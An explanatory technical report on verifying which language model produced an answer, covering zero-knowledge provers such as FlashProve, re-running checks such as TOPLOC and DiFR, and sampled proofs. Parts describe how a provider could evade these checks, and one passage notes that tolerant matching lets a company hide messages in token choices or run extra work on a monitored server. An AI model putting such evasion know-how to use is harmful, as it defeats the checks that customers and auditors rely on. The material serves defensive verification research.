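GPUs suit most of this work, and AI companies already own them. Multi-scalar multiplication consists of many independent additions, which a GPU can divide among its thousands of cores. Lookups gain less, because the cores repeatedly have to wait for each other while computing the fractions. Researchers have also designed special chips and programmed reconfigurable ones, called FPGAs, for individual steps, with large reported speedups. An FPGA design by Hirner and colleagues speeds up one kind of hash-based commitment by up to 264 times.

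The gain for a whole proof is much smaller. With the same FPGA design, a complete prover ran 3.85 times faster. The Chimera system made sumcheck about eight times faster on a GPU, but the full proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, because the commitments became the slowest part. Similarly, if opening commitments takes 25.5% of zkLLM's time, a chip that did it instantly would make the proof only 1.34 times faster.

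Software changes have the same problem. Xia and colleagues made four improvements to zkLLM, such as keeping data on the GPU instead of writing it to disk. Some saved time and others added time, and the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

Few of the specialized designs suit language models. Of the 20 accelerators Xia and colleagues reviewed, nine mainly speed up multi-scalar multiplication or a transform that sumcheck-based provers largely avoid, and none was built around lookups. Only three were tested on neural networks, all of them for image recognition. Chips also take years to design, while the basic mathematics of proof systems has changed several times in a few years. This favours GPUs, including the parts of them made for AI. TensorZKP uses these parts for the prover's arithmetic, with a reported 36-fold gain over ordinary GPU code.

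Generating the witness may be easier to speed up. Provers usually run the model a second time in the proof system's own arithmetic to record its intermediate values. If a provider served an integer version of the model whose numbers stayed below the proof system's prime, the GPU could record those values while it answered the customer. In zkLLM's 2,048-token run, removing the second run entirely would make proving about 1.8 times faster.

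## FlashProve and proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model

In 2024, zkLLM proved a forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) has eight authors, from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, which builds proof systems for blockchains. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic had already publicly promised to build a prototype for "signing" model outputs. An ordinary digital signature would do less than FlashProve because, as Song points out, a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. All the FlashProve measurements below are Anthropic's own.

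### One commitment, many proofs

A provider using FlashProve first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and each customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once. The provider then generates a proof for every finished request, which is 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens. Help Net Security reports that checking a proof of that size takes 21 seconds on one CPU thread and 17 seconds on 24, so most of the check probably has to run sequentially.

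Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes the method as an interactive oracle proof that hash functions turn into a cryptographic one. Proofs of this family usually work like this:

1. The prover writes the values from its calculation as long lists and lengthens each list with an error-correcting code. Two lists that differed in one value before the encoding differ in a large share of their positions afterwards.
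2. It builds a Merkle tree over each encoded list and puts the root into the proof.
3. It hashes everything so far to get random positions (the Fiat-Shamir method) and reveals the entries at those positions, along with the hashes that link them to the root.
4. The verifier checks the hashes and tests whether the entries fit the equations of a correct calculation.

If half the entries in a list are wrong, the probability that 100 random positions all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the verifier reads very little of each list. But each revealed entry comes with a chain of hashes, which makes these proofs megabytes in size, whereas zkLLM's elliptic-curve proofs stay under 200 kB. A large quantum computer could break elliptic curves but, as far as anyone knows, could not forge the hash-based proofs.

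The commitment eventually has to be replaced. The usual reason in systems like this is that each batch of proofs reveals a few more entries of the encoded weights, and the random numbers that the provider mixed in can hide only a limited number. Suppose a provider hides the secret 7 in the line 7 + 3x, where 3 is a random slope and the secret is the line's value at x = 0. Revealing the value at x = 1, which is 10, reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits that point with some slope. If the provider also reveals the value at x = 2, which is 13, anyone can calculate the line and find the secret.

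FlashProve's limit of 688,127 batches covers 16.5 million requests only if the provider fills every batch with 24. A provider that proved requests one at a time would have to commit again after 688,127 requests. One H100 needs about 221 seconds per batch, so it would take almost five years to reach the limit, and the 39 minutes of set-up are negligible by comparison. A provider with a thousand H100s would reach it in under two days. It would then need a new commitment, which would differ from the old one even for identical weights because it contains fresh random numbers. An evaluator who had recorded the old commitment would need evidence that both are to the same weights.

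### Why a mixture of experts helps

In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through every weight. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, and many of its layers contain 128 alternative networks called experts. A small router sends each token to one expert, and every token also passes through a shared network. Each token uses about 17 billion weights, or 4% of the total.

The prover has to prove only the arithmetic that took place, so its work per token depends on the 17 billion active weights, according to Razzaq. A dense model with 400 billion weights would need about 24 times as much arithmetic per token. Infobae notes that FlashProve does not accept dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, a sound proof also has to cover the router's choices, because a provider that sent tokens to the wrong experts would get a different answer from the model's.

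Some of the work does not shrink in this way. Even a single 1,024-token request gives each of the 128 experts an average of eight tokens per layer, so every batch uses most of the experts. The prover probably has to go through most of the 400 billion weights each time, however many requests there are. FlashProve moves the weights from main memory to the GPU in layer-sized pieces, so a model that takes up 200 GB at 4 bits per weight can run on a GPU with 80 GB.

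### How batch size changes the speed

Anthropic's headline speed, about 110 tokens a second on one H100 with 24 CPU cores, applies to 24 requests proved together. Razzaq lists the speeds for three batch sizes:

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s |

The times for 1 and 64 requests follow from the speeds, at 1,024 tokens per request. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a different system with the same name as the Llama model, also cites 58.8 seconds for a single request. Anthropic warns that the batch of 64 is unreliable on 80 GB cards.

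The first two rows fit a fixed time of about 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. The fixed time could come from work on the weights. Sharing those 52 seconds among 24 requests would explain why batching helps so much. Larger batches can't help much more, because at 7 seconds per request the speed could never exceed about 145 tokens a second. The measured time for 64 requests is already slightly longer than this fit predicts.

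This efficiency comes with a delay. A reply may appear within seconds, but the customer has to wait for the batch to fill and then nearly four more minutes for the proof. The system in *Maverick* avoids this delay because the server does no work beyond running the model, but the customer's own computer has to evaluate part of the model.

These speeds count mostly prompt tokens. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the main benchmark checked one generated token per request, within a window of 1,024 tokens. Checking every token of the reply instead made no measurable difference in speed. As with DeepProve, one pass over the finished text covers every position, so checking another one adds little work. The customer does have to check which positions the provider chose, because a proof about the last token doesn't verify the others.

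### What the 72-fold overhead compares

FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load, is relative to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which ran Maverick with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) on eight H100s. With the prover at 111 tokens a second, these ratios imply that vLLM processed about 8,000 and 10,500 tokens a second on each GPU. The prover was equally fast in both comparisons, so the ratio rose only because vLLM uses a GPU better when it has more requests to combine.

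That baseline, as Song and Ticong both describe it, measures prompt processing, in which a server reads the whole prompt in one pass. It is a natural choice because FlashProve also processes a finished text in one pass. But writing a reply, with one pass per token, takes far more GPU time per token. If, for illustration, a generated token took five times as much GPU time as a prompt token, a request with 512 tokens of each would take as much GPU time as 3,072 prompt tokens. Its proof would take as much as 1,024 × 72, or 73,728, prompt tokens, so the overhead would be 24 times rather than 72.

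The baseline's precision could push the ratio the other way, because the server used 8-bit weights and the prover used 4-bit ones. A provider that served the 4-bit version would need less memory and possibly fewer GPUs, so the same proofs would add more overhead relative to serving.

### The cost of a billion tokens

At 111 tokens a second, proving a billion tokens would take roughly 2,500 hours on one H100. Based on the ratio of 72, vLLM would need about 35 H100-hours to process the same text as input. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the proofs would cost about $5,000, or $5 per million tokens. A service handling a billion tokens a day would need 104 GPUs generating proofs around the clock.

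A billion tokens make about 977,000 requests of 1,024 tokens, and their proofs fill about 18 TB. Checking every proof on a single CPU thread would take customers about 5,700 hours. Without batching, the provider's GPU time would rise to about 16,000 H100-hours.

These figures are realistic only for short requests that the provider can group. They also leave out the cost of the CPU cores and 290 GB of main memory that each proving machine needs. The extra computation may matter little to an evaluator, since a test with 10,000 short prompts would need about 26 H100-hours of proofs, which any large AI company could spare.

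### Larger models and longer texts

The 2,500-hour figure can't be scaled to other models by total size alone. If the work per token follows the active weights, a trillion-weight model that used 17 billion of them per token would need about the same arithmetic as Maverick. If it used the same share of its weights as Maverick, about 4%, it would need 2.5 times as much, or about 6,250 H100-hours per billion tokens. Companies with closed models rarely publish the number of active weights, so outsiders usually can't make this rough estimate.

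Total size does affect the other requirements. For a trillion weights, set-up would take about an hour and forty minutes if its time grows in proportion to size, and main memory would grow to about 725 GB. The fixed overhead per batch would probably rise too. These estimates extrapolate from one model, because Anthropic tested FlashProve only on Maverick. Testing a second model of a different size would show whether these requirements grow in proportion.

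The prover's performance on long texts is harder to predict. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, including both prompt and reply, which is less than two pages of English prose. In attention, the model compares each token with itself and all earlier tokens, so each attention calculation involves about 525,000 pairs for 1,024 tokens. For 131,072 tokens, a length that many current models accept, it involves about 8.6 billion pairs, or 128 times as many per token. Each pair needs an exponential, a kind of function that the prover handles by table lookup.

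How much this would matter depends on attention's share of the proving time. If attention took 10% at 1,024 tokens and the rest of the proving time stayed constant per token, each token would take about 14 times as long to prove at 131,072 tokens. With a share of 1%, it would take a little over twice as long. The provider could not avoid this increase by splitting a long conversation into pieces of 1,024 tokens and proving them separately, because each new token depends on the whole conversation.

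Other systems handle longer sequences. Solberg proved 4,096 tokens at a time with Sable, and noze states a limit of 16K tokens for Attestable, a commercial system. Both lengths are far shorter than a long coding session with an AI agent.

### The integer version and the served model

The proof covers a version of Maverick that uses whole-number arithmetic and is made from a third party's published 4-bit weights. It assumes deterministic decoding, in which the server always takes the highest-scoring token or draws tokens with random numbers fixed in advance.

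Anthropic's researchers tested how often an ordinary reply would pass. They used the integer version to score 192 stored replies from floating-point serving. To pass, every token of a reply had to be the integer version's top choice, given the prompt and the tokens before it. None of the 192 passed. Ticong notes that the researchers only scored the replies and did not make full proofs for them.

This result makes the two versions look more different than they are, because a single different token fails the whole reply. Suppose each reply had 500 tokens and the versions agreed on 99% of them, independently at each position. The chance of a perfect match would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so only about one reply in 192 would pass. At 99.9% agreement, about 116 would pass. The result therefore rules out nearly perfect agreement but fits versions that differ in one token out of a hundred. At the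 86.3% agreement that Solberg measured for Qwen2.5-32B, a 20-token reply would pass only about one time in 19. He used human-written text, though, and a model's next-word predictions are usually more confident on text it generated itself.

If the stored replies were randomly sampled, some of the mismatches were not caused by rounding. Sampling sometimes selects a token other than the highest-scoring one, and that token will fail this test even when both versions calculate the same scores.

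The 192 failures support Song's objection that an honest provider may be unable to make a proof, and they are not evidence that anyone swapped a model. Song also sees a problem with attaching proofs only where the versions agree, because whether a proof arrives would then depend on the model's hidden calculations, such as how close two candidate tokens were. A user who sent enough prompts and noted which replies lacked a proof could learn something about those calculations, even though each proof reveals nothing by itself. So a provider would have to either serve the integer version to everyone or give up some secrecy.

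FlashProve also offers a looser scoring rule that accepts some tokens other than the top choice, within limits the user sets, so honest replies pass more often. But Ticong points out that a pass no longer establishes how the text was produced. The strict rule accepts only one reply to each prompt, so it doesn't matter who wrote it, whereas the looser rule accepts many. Limits generous enough for ordinary floating-point serving may also let through replies from a cheaper copy of the same model, whose choices differ from the original's at a similar rate. Before a customer could rely on the looser rule, Anthropic would have to publish how often replies from smaller and more heavily compressed models pass at each setting. The alternative is to check the floating-point run itself, which has drawbacks of its own.

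### Secrecy and deployment

FlashProve leaves a model's architecture visible, which does no harm for Maverick because Meta has published it. For a closed model, the number of layers, their width and the number of experts may be trade secrets, and Song says a proof for a commercial service should protect them, along with hidden system prompts and hidden reasoning. Many services put their own instructions before the customer's question, and the person who checks a proof needs the exact input it covers.

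According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights, and it left this risk out of the first version. A mixture-of-experts model might be exposed if the prover took longer when more tokens went to the same expert, because a rival could then send chosen prompts and learn how the router sorts them. Sable's prover does the same work whatever the tokens are, because it commits to and checks every row of its tables. That would close this particular leak, but a prover that always does the worst-case amount of work is slower than one that skips what it doesn't need.

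A customer also has to get the commitment from someone other than the service being checked. Otherwise, a reseller could publish a cheap model's commitment under an expensive model's name, and every proof would pass.

Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its own products. The researchers called the release an intermediate step and invited others to improve it. The protocol has machine-checked proofs, but the fast verifier that customers would run has no formal guarantee. The code is free to use, but its repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, so a company building on it would have to do its own maintenance.

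### VerInf, Attestable and Sable

VerInf, an earlier prover, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, or about 51 seconds per token, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's report. FlashProve takes 59 seconds for an entire request of 1,024 tokens, which makes it about 900 times faster per token. Using FlashProve's speed on 24 requests at once would raise the factor to about 5,700, but VerInf's figure is for one short text, so the smaller factor is fairer. Even that factor comes from Anthropic, which developed FlashProve, and it could change on different hardware.

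Attestable launched on 11 August 2026 with $20 million in initial funding. Its announcement said that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that the company had solved the problem. It reports speeds of 53 to 77 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, which outsiders still cannot check. noze notes two restrictions that the company calls temporary, the 16K-token window and the use of integers for matrix multiplications. Attestable's customers would therefore face some version of the mismatch that Anthropic found.

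Attestable is faster than FlashProve's 17 tokens a second for one request but slower than its 111 for a batch. Attestable's model, Gemma 4 31B, is dense and uses all 31 billion weights for each token, while FlashProve's model, Maverick, uses 17 billion. Multiplying speed by active weights gives 1.6 to 2.4 trillion weight uses a second for Attestable and 1.9 trillion for FlashProve with a full batch, so the two are about equally fast on this rough measure. The measure ignores the size of the numbers in the calculation and the work of attention, which grows with longer texts.

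Sable took 92 seconds for about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 45 tokens a second. Solberg ran it on a newer GPU than the H100, and his timing excludes a one-time compilation of about 24 minutes per machine. More importantly, Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, and the masking that would make them so takes extra work, so his speed is for an easier task than FlashProve's.

Some published figures come with even less detail. noze cites a preprint's claim of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one CPU core, but the preprint has not been peer reviewed and does not describe the experiment.

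A fair ranking would need someone other than the builders to run each system on the same GPU with the same model, text length, batch size and soundness error. FlashProve makes this difficult because it requires a mixture-of-experts model and so can't run Gemma 4 31B. Independent tests can also change the comparison considerably, as Xia and colleagues' tests of zkLLM and DeepProve did.

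## TOPLOC, DiFR and checking by re-running the model

FlashProve and its competitors let a person check an answer without having the weights, but generating the proof takes the provider dozens of times more computation than generating the answer. A verifier who has the weights can instead run the model again on the same prompt and compare the results, which lets the provider keep serving the ordinary floating-point model.

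Re-running also takes less processor time than the original run, because the verifier, like FlashProve's prover, can process the finished reply in one pass. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this is three to five times as fast as generating text. The saving applies only to the reply, though. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites usage data in which the average request has about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 reply tokens. If generating a token takes five times as long as reading one, serving that request takes as much processor time as reading 8,400 tokens, and checking it takes as much as reading 6,000, or 71% of the serving time. Verifiers save far more by checking only a random selection of requests.

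### Why the same model gives different numbers

Floating-point rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order depends on which routine, called a kernel, the GPU's software chooses for the shape of the data, and the shape changes with the number of other customers' requests in the same batch. The resulting differences are tiny and change which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost equal scores. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, gave 80 different replies.

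Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that very little of this is random. When he fixed the set-up, including the batch size, repeated runs matched to the last bit, whatever the other requests in the batch contained. The one source of randomness he found was atomic addition, in which parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. In his tests, only some models with integer-compressed weights used it. However, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that when a fixed model was run repeatedly on a GPU with a fixed input, four of 20 repeats produced different tokens.

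Providers can also remove the variation. Cankaya cites kernels that give the same result at any batch size. One early version reduced throughput by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own kernels. *MarginGate* (2026) re-checks only the steps where the top scores nearly tie, which was 18.56% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends replaying whole batches or using integer arithmetic.

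### Predicting a GPU's output on a CPU

A verifier may not own the same type of GPU as the provider, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. For example, it copies how an A100 lines up a group of products in a 26-bit window, cuts off the digits that fall outside it, and adds the rest as integers. For the chip's approximate exponential function, he made a 4 GB table by recording the output for every possible 32-bit input.

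He tested the program on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The program's results exactly matched those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 for the feed-forward part of a layer. It also reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared for attention over 4,000 tokens. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports similar exact matches for isolated matrix products in 100,000 random cases. *SFU-Sim* (2026) replaces lookup tables like Cankaya's with exact models of the chip's special functions.

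To make this possible, the provider has to record:

- the GPU model;
- the exact weights, in the number format it serves;
- how it divides the model among GPUs;
- the software versions and any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every forward pass.

It must also avoid atomic additions. The emulator covers only NVIDIA GPUs and dense models so far, but Cankaya expects mixture-of-experts models to need no new kinds of arithmetic. On H100-generation chips, short texts can trigger proprietary kernels that he has not modelled.

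If a verifier requires exact matches, a company can't blame a mismatch on rounding. If the verifier accepts approximate matches, the company could hide messages in its choice among acceptable tokens, or run extra work on a monitored server. Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 randomly chosen replies gives a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1% of its replies, and that about 30 CPUs could do this every day. But the 3,200 replies come from 50 batches of 64, and the calculation treats them as independent. If a company misreported 0.1% of its batches in full, the verifier would have only 50 independent checks and a 5% chance of catching it. The verifier would need 64 times as much computing to restore the 96% chance.

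### TOPLOC

Where nobody has recorded the batch sizes, the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations, the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. Large activations barely change when the order of addition changes. Small ones can change completely, because they are often what remains after two large numbers cancel. TOPLOC therefore uses only the largest:

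1. Every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the last layer's activations (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B) and keeps the 128 largest, with their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that gives each value at its position. If the two largest values were 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5, the line 3 + 2x would fit both, and the provider would store only the 3 and the 2. With 128 values it stores 128 coefficients. It calculates in whole numbers modulo a fixed number, so the polynomial itself adds no rounding errors.
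3. It sends the coefficients, at two bytes each, plus two bytes that describe how it shortened the positions. This makes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for all the activations.
4. The verifier runs the model over the whole text, finds its own 128 largest activations, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions.
5. It compares the two sets of values. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For 16-bit models the check fails if more than 38 exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average or by more than 8 at the median.

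Ong and colleagues tested three models of about 8 to 10 billion weights. For the hardware tests, they generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts and switched between A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs. They also varied the attention software. In honest runs, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. When the provider ran a different model, at least 125 did. A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement changed at least 95 exponents, and a short one to praise tacos changed at least 67. The check also caught every provider that ran a model in 16-bit precision instead of the promised 32-bit.

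Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed substitutions. However, they set the thresholds after looking at error statistics from these same experiments, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on new data. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 400 replies would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, or up to about 7,500 false accusations a day for a service that sends a million replies a day.

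The TOPLOC paper also says that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions is small, and that light fine-tuning or a minor change to the prompt is harder to detect. A provider can also write the reply with a cheaper model, then run the correct model once over the finished text and send those activations. TOPLOC would accept them because it shows only that the correct model has processed the text. The provider would still save the cost of generating the reply token by token with the correct model.

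*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with the help of strangers' GPUs. The project used TOPLOC to check the strangers' work up to 100 times faster than they had produced it. The strangers could not tell which batches the validators would check, so cheating on any batch risked a penalty.

### DiFR

DiFR has two versions, and the simpler one also checks how the provider chose each token. Most serving software samples a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate it.

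Suppose "Lima" scores 5.0 and "Cusco" 4.0, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 5.3 and 5.1, so the model should choose "Lima". If the provider returned "Cusco", the gap is 0.2. Rounding could explain a very small gap, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. Token-DiFR caps each gap and averages the results over many tokens. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, so their gap was zero.

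Without the seed, a verifier can only measure how likely the tokens were on average. Karvonen and colleagues got a 4-bit copy of the model past that test by adjusting its sampling temperature, which controls how random the token choices are, until the average was right.

Activation-DiFR, the other version, compares activations as TOPLOC does. The provider and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which shrinks a list of thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between lists. The verifier then measures the distance between the two short lists. The verifier doesn't need the sampling seed for this check, but can't tell from it whether the provider chose the tokens properly.

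Karvonen and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, with three models and nine set-ups per model. The table gives their results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from several GPU set-ups. A score of 1 means the method separates honest and altered runs perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The scores count only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

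| Change by the provider | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Wrong sampling seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.507 |

The paper's headline score, above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, was calculated without the 1% limit. Token-DiFR missed the temperature change completely here, but caught it within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider. Activation-DiFR needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

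In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public services that ran Llama 3.1 8B. They requested replies without random sampling, so they didn't need seeds. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit original, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows a difference from the reference, but not necessarily cheating. A low score doesn't rule out cheating either, because a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for requests without random sampling, the kind an inspector is likely to send.

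### Checking without a trusted verifier

TOPLOC and DiFR assume that the verifier re-runs the model and reports the result honestly. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for networks in which strangers run models for each other. The system randomly picks one node to answer a request and several to re-run it. Each verifier commits to its activations in a Merkle tree before the system randomly chooses which positions it must reveal. A program on a blockchain compares the revealed values within a tolerance, and verifiers whose values don't match lose a deposit. Without such a penalty, a lazy verifier could approve everything without checking and usually be right.

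VeriLLM needs an honest majority across the whole network, but not in every group of verifiers. If 30% of nodes were malicious, about 22% of three-member groups would have a malicious majority. A provider can appeal a wrongful rejection to a new group, but one that cheated and was accepted has no reason to appeal.

Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% as much compute as inference. Their formula divides the prompt length by the combined length of the prompt and reply, so it omits the compute the verifier needs to process the reply. For the average request in Cankaya's data, the same formula gives 90%.

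### Verde and the referee

In refereed delegation, two or more providers run the same job, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. The correct answer wins if at least one provider is honest. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the idea to machine learning. If two providers return different results for the same input, the dispute goes as follows:

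1. Each provider sends the referee a hash for every operation in its run, in an agreed order.
2. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. The providers agree on everything before it.
3. Both providers reveal their record of that operation, which contains its type and the hashes of its inputs and outputs.
4. If the types differ, the referee checks the model's description. If an input differs, it compares that input with the committed weights or with the output of an earlier operation that both providers accept. If only the output differs, it recomputes that one operation.

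Recomputing a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model. For training jobs, the referee first finds the training step where the results differ. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) narrows the dispute further, to a single neuron, and proves that the correct claim wins if one of the two parties is honest.

Verde needs honest providers to get identical bits, because otherwise the referee would find one of them at fault for a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. It slowed inference with Llama 3.1 8B by 98% on an 80 GB A100, and with the 1-billion-weight model by 58% on a 40 GB A100 and 218% on an older T4. With two providers, an 8B job therefore takes about four times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. These slowdowns are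 relative to 32-bit arithmetic, and most providers use 16 bits or fewer, so the real overhead is probably higher. RepOps also supports only one GPU per provider. *TAO* (2025) sets an error tolerance for each operation, so providers don't need identical bits and only larger differences count as disputes.

Arun and colleagues estimated that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. FlashProve's overhead is 72 times, which reduces Verde's advantage over cryptographic proofs to a factor of about 18. If both of Verde's providers return the same wrong answer, the referee has no dispute to settle. Two providers that rent machines in the same data centre could easily share a fault.

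### Whether re-running makes proofs unnecessary

For open models, re-running makes proofs unnecessary for most purposes. A customer can download the weights and check a sample of replies with far less compute than proving them would take, and the provider doesn't have to switch to an integer version of the model. Customers who can't run the model have to trust someone else to do it and let them see the prompts. With a proof, these customers could check the answer themselves.

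Customers of closed models can't use any of these methods, because they don't have the weights. They usually also lack the provider's hidden instructions and the seed. A customer can instead ask trivial questions and compare the distribution of one-word answers with a known fingerprint of the model, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes. This costs little, but it tests the service in general and can't show which model wrote a particular reply.

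If the company gives an auditor the weights, the full prompts and the seeds, the auditor can hash the weights, check the hash against the published commitment, and re-run whichever replies it chooses. Everyone else then has to trust the auditor. A rival company could run its own replica without trusting anyone, but no company would give its most valuable model to a competitor. Verde has the same problem with closed models. Every provider needs the weights, so the company would choose all the providers, and outsiders would have little reason to believe that any of them is independent.

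*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise for closed models. The client picks parts of the calculation and recomputes them inside a trusted execution environment, so the weights can stay secret, but the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer again.

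## Proving only a random sample of the computation

Checking a model's computation by re-running it requires the weights, and proving all of it takes a lot of compute. Proving only a random sample takes less compute and can keep the weights secret. The provider commits to a record of the whole run, then proves a few randomly chosen parts of it. However, a provider that did only most of the computation correctly has a good chance of passing.

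### Commit first, then sample

Sampling systems work in the same order:

1. The provider divides the run into blocks, such as the layers of the model, and records the numbers that pass from each block to the next.
2. It commits to all of these numbers.
3. Only then does a random choice pick some of the blocks.
4. For each chosen block, the provider proves that the committed inputs and weights give the committed outputs.

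A provider that knew the sampled blocks in advance would have to compute only those correctly. As in zkComposer, neighbouring blocks share one set of committed numbers.

Suppose a fraction s of the blocks is bad, meaning that their outputs don't follow from their inputs. One random draw lands on a good block with probability 1 − s, and k independent draws all land on good blocks with probability (1 − s)^k. The verifier therefore catches the provider with probability

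1 − (1 − s)^k.

If half the blocks are bad and the verifier draws five, the chance of drawing at least one bad block is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. This chance doesn't depend on the number of blocks, so five draws work as well for a large model as for a small one.

Sampling works badly when few blocks are bad. If one block in 163 is bad and the verifier draws five different blocks, the chance of catching it is 5/163, or 3.1%. To catch it half the time, the verifier would have to draw 82 blocks. Full proofs such as FlashProve's avoid this problem with an error-correcting code. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a sampled run has no such code, and that a stronger proof for each block doesn't help catch a bad block the verifier never draws.

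Sampling is more useful to a customer who suspects cost-cutting than to an evaluator who fears deliberate tampering. A provider that saves money by running a cheaper model usually produces many bad blocks, which makes a random sample more likely to include one. A provider that changes a single step produces very few, so a sample is more likely to miss them, even though the change may alter the answer.

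### Retries and the number of samples

Under Fiat-Shamir, if the random sample includes a bad block, the provider can change the record and try again in private. If half the blocks are bad and the sample is five random draws, an average of one attempt in 32 passes. In a test with GPT-2 on a laptop, *Seal, Then Sample* measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt, so 32 attempts would take 0.4 seconds.

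Drawing more samples makes this impractical. A provider that makes Q attempts gets a bad run through with probability at most Q(1 − s)^k. With Song's limits of 2⁶⁴ attempts and a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success, 104 draws at s = 0.5 are just enough. He reserves half of the 2⁻⁴⁰ for other possible errors in the proof, which raises the number to 105.

His system, FlashProve-Next, draws 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in all. The pools hold the computation for the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the choices of tokens. In a request with 10,000 prompt tokens and 500 reply tokens, the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so in a single pool the whole reply could be wrong without coming near the 50% threshold. Lowering the threshold to 20% raises the total to 981 samples, and lowering it to 10% raises it to 2,073, which makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much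 computation.

Alternatively, the client or an auditor can choose the sample by replying to the provider's commitment with a random number. A public beacon, a service that publishes random values at fixed times, can also supply the number. Song's version needs 51 draws per pool, or 153 in all, though he also relaxes the target to a 2⁻²⁰ chance over 2³⁰ attempts. The auditor must accept exactly one commitment per request, because otherwise the provider could register many and later use the luckiest. An outsider who checks the proof later also needs evidence that the random number came after the commitment.

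### Five blocks of Llama-2-70B

*Seal, Then Sample* describes SLP (Sampled Layerwise Proofs), a system built on DeepProve's code. SLP divides Llama-2-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, into 163 blocks, about two per layer. It always proves the first and last blocks, because they connect the run to the prompt and the answer, and it proves three more chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 blocks is bad, SLP has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of detecting it, compared with 3.1% if all five blocks were chosen at random. Proving 20 random blocks would raise the chance to 12.4%, or to about 66% if eight blocks were bad.

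Committing to all 163 blocks and proving five took 1,259 seconds on a server with 2 TB of memory and no GPU. The proof was 4.34 MiB, and a verifier without the weights checked it in 46 seconds. The 1,259 seconds exclude the slowest step, running the integer version of the model and recording its values. That step took 48,706 seconds (13.5 hours), mostly because the program used a single thread. The model's window was only eight tokens, and the figures come from one run.

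The savings from sampling are clearer in tests on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights and 47 blocks. Proving every block took 1,256 seconds, and proving seven took 277. Proving 15% of the blocks took 22% of the time, partly because the provider has to commit to every block however few the verifier picks.

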